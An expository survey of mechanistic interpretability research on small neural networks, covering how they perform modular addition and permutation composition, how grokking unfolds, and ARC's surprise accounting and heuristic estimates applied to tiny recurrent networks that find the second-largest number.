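- 1 and 11 at frequency 12
- 29 and 42 at frequency 18
- 20 and 51 at frequency 21
- 14 and 57 at frequency 22

Each frequency alone barely separates 6 from its two neighbours, but only 6 is in the right place on all four circles. This has been called the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

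McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can separate the right answer from the rest using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, their formula implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than 0.6 at least half the time. As predicted, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. For the composite modulus 66, trained networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

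The theory does not explain one exception, MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, far more than the task requires, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this. The theory is also deliberately abstract. It describes which answers each group of neurons makes more likely but not how the weights produce this effect, so it is compatible with real differences between clock and pizza.

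*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally at all. The researchers looked at the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons, just after attention, where the clock and pizza algorithms should differ most. They assume that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and prove that the clock's circle does not arise in either of two cases. If the two waves always have the same phase (the same starting point), the neurons of one frequency together represent the pizza's disc of midpoints. If the phases are independent, these neurons represent a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate.

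In hundreds of trained networks, the phases mostly matched, whether attention was constant or learned. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example contained the disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Only MLPs that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus.

Researchers agree that these networks represent numbers as waves at particular frequencies, and that the right answer gets the highest logit because it is the only answer at which all the waves peak. They disagree about whether learned attention multiplies, and so whether the clock is a separate mechanism. The disc finding is strong evidence that the clock is not separate, at least at the input to the MLP layer. But the two published networks differ later in the computation. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b, the pizza network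 scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

Yip and colleagues give a reason not to rely on logits to tell a clock from a pizza. Their network had constant attention, so it should be a pizza, but its logits fit the clock formula better (R² = 0.98) than the pizza formula (0.86). They trace this to a weak second wave in each neuron, at double its main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's logit where the pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar companion circles but thought they had little effect on predictions.

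### The MLP layer as an integral

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. each described the MLP layer by running it on every input. This amounts to a table of its behaviour, with no compression. Yip et al. aimed to replace the table with an explanation of how ReLU neurons double an angle.

They found two regularities in the weights. Nearly every neuron has one main frequency, which is the same in its input and its output, and its output phase is twice its input phase φ. If a frequency had infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their combined contribution to the logit of c would be proportional to an integral with an exact solution:

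∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over φ from −π to π. It produces the angle-doubling that the pizza algorithm requires because ReLU cuts off the negative half of each wave, leaving a signal that contains a wave of twice the frequency, which the second cosine picks out.

A real network has finitely many neurons, about 116 for frequency 12. Each one acts as a rectangle under the curve, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width is set by the size of the neuron's weights. Summing the neurons is therefore numerical integration, since it approximates the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues measured the error of this approximation and proved an upper bound on it. The errors below are fractions of the integral's average size.

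| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Provable limit, in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance of 0.1 from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 0.2. The proof adds up these worst cases, plus an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled. This takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c at once. The limits are not vacuous, because they are below 1.

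These limits are still 10 to 16 times the actual error. The main reason, as with the proofs about the largest of four numbers, is cancellation, here between rectangles that stick out above the curve and others that fall short of it. The neurons' uneven spacing loosens the limits further. If the 116 neurons were evenly spaced, the same method would give a limit of about 0.2. Yip and colleagues say they do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, and they regard this as a gap in their understanding of the network.

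The gap between the provable error limits and the measured errors matters because it determines what one can prove about the answers. For 20 + 45, the right answer leads by 2.11. Errors at the provable limits could change this lead by about 2.8, enough to make the network wrong, while errors of the measured size could change it by only about 0.2. (This rough calculation weights the four frequencies equally and ignores the pizza's distance factor.) So the explanation is accurate, but the proof confirms only part of it and doesn't guarantee correct addition. Checking every input can provide that guarantee here, but only because there are so few inputs.

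The integral describes most networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 with different random seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Another 27 had fewer than 10 exceptions among their 512 neurons. The 100 networks had 358 frequencies between them, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 295 of these (82%). The median provable error bound for these was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a naive bound. The phases were close to evenly spread in only 54 of the 100 networks.

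### When the circles form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could go back through training and look for them. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the key frequencies left in its logits, so it falls as the circles begin to work. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples with only the key frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Training had three phases:

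- **Memorisation** (up to epoch 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data): excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was not yet using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat.
- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): the network lost its memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

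The jump therefore comes after thousands of epochs of gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with less total weight. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But weight decay cannot be essential in every setting, because Power and colleagues did not use it in the division run that took nearly a million steps.

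Grokking is also not a sign that a network has found a formula like this one. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) link it to the overall size of the weights. They produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers typically derive the progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so the measures do not predict when a jump will come.

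Two recent studies examined the circles without relying on a list of frequencies. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured how prominent the clearest loop in a network's embeddings is. With modulus 197, this measure stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to 0.20–0.25 as the network began to generalise. When they shuffled 20% or more of the training answers, the network did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the loop signature disappeared. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, saw the embeddings of a 48-layer transformer change from a shapeless cloud to a ring while the estimated complexity of its weights fell sharply.

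In both studies, the ring appears at about the time of the jump, although the circuit forms earlier. Nanda and colleagues also found that the embeddings became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup, so the circles seem to start working while other structure still hides them, and to become visible once that structure is gone.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The paper proves, for a simplified network, that the frequency with the largest starting share and the best-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the others, so small initial differences determine which frequency dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives from statistics of the training data how the weights come to form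 waves, instead of assuming that waves are the right way to describe them.

The structure can form even in a network that never generalises. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97. When 30% of the training answers were deliberately wrong, the networks got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, worse than guessing. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. The replacement supplies some of the answer, since it assumes waves and gives every neuron equal weight, but the frequencies and phases come from the failed network.

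### A continuous formula for a discrete task

The sum of cosines, a continuous formula, is a compact and close to faithful description of these networks, while the discrete description "add and take the remainder" is not faithful. The sum of cosines predicts that 25 is the runner-up for 20 + 45 while 7 is far behind, and it predicts what happens if someone deletes frequency 12. The discrete description predicts neither. The formula takes one line and a handful of frequencies, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues has about 226,000 weights and the full table has 12,769 rows.

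A discrete description of the mechanism seems possible, but it is longer. In Swaroop's networks, the input weights are close to square waves, which take only two values, rather than smooth waves. One version of the replacement sets every weight to +1 or −1. A neuron then outputs 2 if both of its inputs have weight +1, and 0 otherwise. So each neuron is active only when a and b are both in its own sets of numbers, and it then raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of the rest. In networks trained on correct answers, this replacement gets 98.4% of unseen pairs right, compared with 99.98% for the originals.

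Recording a frequency and three phases for each of the 256 neurons takes roughly 7,000 bits. That is about a ninth of the 62,000 bits in the full table, but far more than the formula takes. The formula is so short because it relies on a continuous approximation, identified by Yip and colleagues, which treats the sum over neurons as an integral and so removes the individual phases.

A network can seem to have no compact description only because nobody has tried the right ordering of its inputs. Earlier researchers reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a clock-like mechanism for this task too, based on exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. A wave that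 is simple when the numbers are ordered by exponent spreads over all frequencies when they are in the usual order.

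## Composing permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects gives BACDE, and then moving the last object to the front gives EBACD. Doing the steps in the opposite order gives AEBCD. The task is to compose two permutations of five objects, which means finding the single permutation with the same effect as one followed by the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. A single composition is much easier than a long chain of them, and the brute-force check takes seconds. Even so, two teams studied the same kind of network on this task and reached incompatible explanations of how the network works.

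### Groups, cosets and representations

The 120 permutations form a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third, one element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, so modular addition is a special case of the same task, and an easier one because the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

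A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, because composing any two of them also leaves it there. A subgroup divides the group into blocks of equal size, called cosets. Here there are five cosets of 24 permutations each, one for each place the object in place 5 can go.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For permutations of five objects, the obvious choice is the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder five coordinates. Reordering never changes the sum of the coordinates, so one dimension is redundant, and removing it leaves the 4 × 4 matrices of the "standard" representation. This is one of seven irreducible representations, which are those that do not split into smaller ones. Another is the sign, which is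 +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are the rotations at each frequency.

### Two explanations of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that a network looks up a representation matrix for each input and multiplies the two matrices. For each candidate answer, the network then multiplies this product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which happens when the candidate is right. For addition modulo 113, the procedure reduces to the sum of cosines.

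The main network had one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and trained on 40% of the input pairs. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with these traces cut the loss by 70%. Seven neurons dealt with the sign representation, 119 with the standard representation, and 2 never fired.

This account does not fully explain how the network multiplies the matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found the product matrix in the neurons' outputs, and removing it destroyed the network's performance. But they worked out how ReLU neurons compute the product only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product accounts for 11% of the variance, while the two input matrices, before multiplication, account for 77%.

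Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign. They noticed that the input to nearly every neuron takes only a few distinct values and is constant on cosets.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the composition moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves this object to some place j, and the second moves the object in some place i to place 1, so the composition passes the test exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 2j − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2i from the second. These sum to 2(j − i), which is zero only if i = j. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the logits of all answers that move the object from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify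 the composed permutation.

When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. But their account allows many sets of values that cancel when i = j, including some bad choices. If two of the five values were equal, for instance, the neuron would miss some wrong answers. The account also constrains the output weights only loosely and omits the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit.

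The logits cannot show which account is correct. In the standard representation, a candidate's trace is the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. The trace is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. Counting shared cosets also counts these matches, so the logits would correlate with the trace under either account.

### Five vectors and five values

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed (*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, 2024). In their account, each circuit uses a finite set of vectors that the group permutes. In the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and applying a permutation's matrix reorders them. Networks that compose permutations of four objects instead learn vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron.

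Each circuit also has a fixed direction a, and measuring the five vectors along it gives five values, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example. There is a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors (or several that act as one), and all of them use the same five values. If the network applies permutation y first and x second, the circuit's logit for a candidate z is proportional to

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

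where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′, and ρ(z) is the matrix for z.

With five vectors, the formula amounts to checking each of a candidate answer's five placements, such as "place 5 to place 1". Each placement has its own neuron, which lowers the candidate's logit if it fires. For the right answer, all five neurons have an input of zero, so none fires. For a wrong answer, the inputs still add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and its neuron fires.

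In the opening example, the right answer is EBACD. For the candidate EBADC, the two misplaced objects give inputs of 2 and −2, so its logit is 2 lower than the right answer's. For BEACD, the inputs are 8 and −8, so its logit is 8 lower.

This description is closer to a discrete program than the sum of cosines, since it consists of yes/no tests on placements. It still contains real numbers, because the five values determine how far behind each wrong answer falls. It is also compact. A 128-neuron network has about 46,000 weights even after consecutive matrices are multiplied together, whereas a circuit needs only a set of vectors, a direction and a scale.

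Permutations of five objects have two four-dimensional representations. The account also explains why networks learn the standard one much more often, which Chughtai and colleagues had been unable to explain. The smallest set of vectors that the group permutes has 5 members in the standard representation and 10 in the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other. The six-dimensional representation would need 400, and none of their 50 networks learned it.

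### One forward pass for 14,400 inputs

In the formula, x and y only reorder the vectors. Since the sum covers every pair, one can relabel the vectors to undo this reordering, which turns the formula into

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The inputs now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what remains of the candidate z after undoing both inputs. It is the identity exactly when z is the right answer. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 logits, assigned to the answers in a different order, so the right answer always leads the runner-up by the same amount, which is 2 with the example values. If a network followed the formula exactly, running it on one input pair would give its lead on all 14,400.

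A trained network follows the formula only approximately, so the proof also has to bound the difference:

1. Build the idealised network from the explanation, and check that the group really does permute its vectors and that a is the same for every neuron.
2. Run it once to find the right answer's lead.
3. For each input pair, use the weights of both networks to limit how far the trained network's logits can move this lead.
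4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

A bound based on a wrong explanation cannot exceed the true accuracy, because the limits are calculated from the trained network's actual weights. Calculating these limits takes most of the time, which grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the search for the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for most of the others, with an average of 50.4%. They also turned the coset account into a proof, but its bound was 0% for every network. The idealised coset networks did give the right answer a lead, but the limit on how much they could differ from the trained networks was much larger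 than that lead.

Many of the zeros came from networks that did not fit the new account. In some, the direction *a* varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as networks do in modular addition. The two groups made up 45% of the networks. The average bound for the rest was 91.7%.

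Networks departed from the account more often in other groups, with 48% doing so for permutations of four objects and 78% for the 60 even permutations of five objects. The account therefore describes some networks well, but nobody yet has an equally complete one for the rest. All 100 networks in the main test had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so those properties alone could not have distinguished the networks that fit the account from those that did not.

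### Interventions and proofs as tests

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with causal interventions on their networks, and the results matched all of their predictions. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives mean accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

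| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has the same kind of effect on both tasks, so the interventions tested features that several algorithms share. Stander and colleagues found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. But this replacement also lowered the loss in modular addition. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the halves of x cancel when summed over all the neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network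 that is already right more confident.

The successful interventions were only weak evidence for the coset account, although a failed one would have been strong evidence against it. A proof with a bound near 100% is strong evidence for an explanation, because the idealised network must be close enough to the real one to guarantee the right answer on nearly every input. A low bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Even a bound near 100% doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that would work.

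A vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in the proof. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the worst-case assumptions they made in turning the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The search for vectors can also fail, because it relies on a fragile clustering step, which they ran several times for each network, keeping the best result. The 0% for cosets therefore doesn't refute the coset account. In fact, they prove that a neuron's weights have the form they propose exactly when the weights are constant on cosets and also belong to a single irreducible representation. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but lacked an account of how the neurons fit together.

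### Later work on groups

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this structure in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They study a simplified network that is trained on the complete table of compositions and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. They prove that, for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with its input and output weights aligned as Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem describes neurons one at a time and does not explain why the vectors form a finite set or why neurons share a direction, and the single-pass check depends on both.

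Two forum posts from June 2026 compare the older accounts on two groups of 104 elements each. The groups have different subgroups, but the traces of their representations are identical. *How a network learns a finite group* reports that a simple readout of the network's internal vectors often identified cosets perfectly. A readout that used only the group representations the network had learned did at least as well on average, so the cosets added no information.

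This result fits the account of Wu and colleagues, in which the coset pattern follows from the permuted vectors. It is a weak test of the original coset account because the post examines only normal subgroups, for which combining with the subgroup from the left or from the right gives the same cosets. The neurons in the example above use subgroups that are not normal.

The results of such comparisons can also change easily between posts. The earlier post, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, measured how much the logits depend on the matrices beyond their traces. It found no significant difference between the groups in 27 matched pairs of runs, and attributed this to a real absence of difference rather than too little data. The later post, with 105 pairs, found a clear difference in the opposite direction from its author's prediction.

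Other work goes beyond finite groups. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to modular multiplication that includes numbers with no inverse, such as 2 modulo 6. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group for which mathematicians have a finite procedure for simplifying products. Because the group is infinite, brute force cannot check every product.

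## Estimates in place of proofs: tiny recurrent networks and random networks

The proofs described so far lose much of their strength because they assume the worst about the unexplained parts of a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict AI systems' behaviour from their weights, therefore wants to replace proofs with estimates that treat those parts as typical.

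### Typical instead of worst-case

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives another reason to relax the standard of proof, besides these loose worst-case bounds, which is that it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random, but a proof would have to rule out every pattern that could make zeros more or less common.

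ARC instead assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. The best guess for a sum of 32 terms, each +1 or −1 with no known pattern, is then 0. Such guesses can be wrong, as in an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, where a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the default guess is that both are true 1/16 of the time. The right answer is 1/8, because the brackets share x₂. The estimate changes once someone points this out, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

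ARC has tried this on the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Its estimate roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The result is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are.

A mechanistic estimate of a network's average behaviour comes from reasoning about its weights, without sampling inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule of never assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones.

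Its example is estimating whether more of the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Sampling would give an estimate that the even group leads by about 4% of all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator starts from the guess that the two groups are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. It therefore counts a lead of 40 among the 1,000 checked and no lead among the rest, so its estimate as a share of all the numbers is very close to zero. The estimator may check numbers chosen at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

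### Counting surprise

Surprise accounting is ARC's measure of how much an explanation explains. It counts surprise in bits, so a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2 adds one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, which comes from required checks that could have turned out otherwise, plus the surprise that remains once one has the explanation.

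ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 settings of its eight input bits. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. Each row of the table adds an observation to those above it.

| Observation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
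| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The observation in the second row takes one bit to specify, because the final gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR makes 256 TRUEs in a row less surprising. The third observation hardly helps by itself, but together with the fourth it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

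ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If only one in 2^40 settings of the weights would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation whose total surprise is no larger than this counts as a full understanding, because there is no reason to expect a better one. Under this standard, a lookup table is sometimes acceptable, because there may be no explanation with lower total surprise for a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

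### The matching sampling principle

ARC's second, more practical standard compares the error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

In the full statement, a network M takes an input in two parts, a context c that the estimator sees and a remainder x that it has to average over. For every architecture, there should be one estimator that works for every setting of the weights, given a suitable explanation of those weights. The explanation can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the list of weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

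- **Running time:** at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]], where E and Var are the average and the variance over the variable in the subscript.
- **Method:** the estimator must be mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the mean squared error of an estimate made by averaging 1/ε² random samples. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, the standard deviation of one right-or-wrong result is about 0.21. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its estimate of the accuracy should typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

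ARC argues that deduction should be able to match sampling because any error in the default guess that is too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. Suppose a circuit reads 100 random bits, the default guess is that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that some gates share inputs, as in the earlier example. Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation would then list the 10 bits, and the estimator would check all 1,024 settings. With time for only 512, it would do slightly better than sampling, which is why the general principle is only that deduction can match sampling.

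### Ten weights, then thirty-two

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of small trained networks as test cases for these ideas. The networks, described in *AlgZoo*, have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

These recurrent networks read a sequence one number at a time and keep a hidden state, which consists of the outputs of a few ReLU neurons. At each step, the network multiplies the old state by a recurrent matrix, adds the new number times a set of input weights, and applies ReLU. After the last number, an output matrix turns the state into one logit per position. The numbers are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

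The smallest of these networks has two neurons, A and B, and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It has 10 weights. Rescaling the neurons, which does not change the network's behaviour, reveals a pattern:

- The input weight is +1 for A and −1 for B.
- Each neuron's effect on itself at the next step is negative, with a weight between −1 and 0. Its effect on the other neuron is positive, with a weight of at least 1.
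- A raises the logit for the first position and lowers the logit for the second. B does the reverse.

If every weight is exactly +1 or −1, the network always answers correctly. Take the sequence 3, 1. After the 3, A is 3 and B is 0. At the next step, A receives −3 + 1 = −2 and outputs 0, while B receives 3 − 1 = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number. The second logit minus the first is always twice the result of subtracting the second number from the first.

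In the trained network, this difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which neurons are active. The (x₀, x₁) plane splits into six wedges, each with its own pair of coefficients. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the unequal coefficients favour the right answer. The other two lie along the line x₀ = x₁, where both neurons are active and the answer is reliable only if the coefficients are equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

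The network's dividing line is off by 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two wedges, or 1/2,048 of a radian in total, out of 2π for the full circle. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should be wrong on about one in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

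ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. Almost nothing is left over because the explanation predicts the error rate nearly exactly. (The 4 bits seem unnecessary, since working through the wedges shows that the sizes already checked determine which coefficient is larger.) ARC considers the network fully understood because training probably had to supply about 40 bits too, mainly to make the coefficients nearly equal.

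The method amounts to checking every wedge, which would not count as understanding in a larger network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bits of surprise would soon exceed the bits in the weights.

The network with 32 weights already requires a better method. It has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time.

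### Five neurons out of sixteen

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads 10 numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, so checking regions one by one is infeasible. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found five whose weights are close to 0, +1 or −1.

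In the table, nᵢ is the previous output of neuron i, and x is the number the network has just read. The last column shows the outputs after the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 if the weights are exactly 0 or ±1.

| Neuron | New output | Meaning | After 3, 1, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄) | Largest number before the latest | 5 |
| 4 | ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄) | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
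| 7 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x) | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 3 |
| 6 | ReLU(n₂ − x) | The same, leaving out the number just before the latest | 1 |
| 1 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x) | The same, leaving out the number two before the latest | 3 |

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the previous sum and neuron 4 to the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't, so the sum remains the maximum. After the inputs 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2.

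Neurons 6 and 1 compute leave-one-out maxima. A leave-one-out maximum is the largest number left after one particular number is excluded. Excluding a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the result is the second-largest number. In the example, neuron 6 excludes the 5 and outputs 1. Adding back the latest number, 2, gives 3, the second-largest.

ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that computes all 10 leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. Because the state starts at zero, the computed maxima are never negative, so they cannot represent a negative second-largest number. The second-largest number is negative in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, about 1%, which may account for most of the remaining errors.

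The handmade network does not explain the trained one. It needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, and most of the trained network's neurons have no counterpart in it. Most of the 11 neurons not in the table have dense connections and no obvious function. Even the five in the table have weights that are only approximately 0 or ±1, and ARC has not worked out how the resulting errors affect the output. The analysis shows how a network could do the task and that the trained network does something partly similar, but it does not yield the figure of 95.3%.

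### Attempts on the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with an error no larger than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, the method should be tested on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. Sampling is hard to beat here because each run takes only about 3,000 multiplications. With 30 million multiplications, sampling typically estimates the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

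Readers of the announcement partly described the network. One found that the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that vary with how long ago the largest one appeared. This accounts for 99.2% of the variance, but the reader called it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero. When ARC asked for an estimate of the accuracy, Keane analyzed the network as a series of linear steps but did not give an estimate.

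In August, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be a huge milestone. A commenter on that post claimed to have done it by summing over cases where two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close for the network to tell apart. The commenter reported an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled value, but kept the code private.

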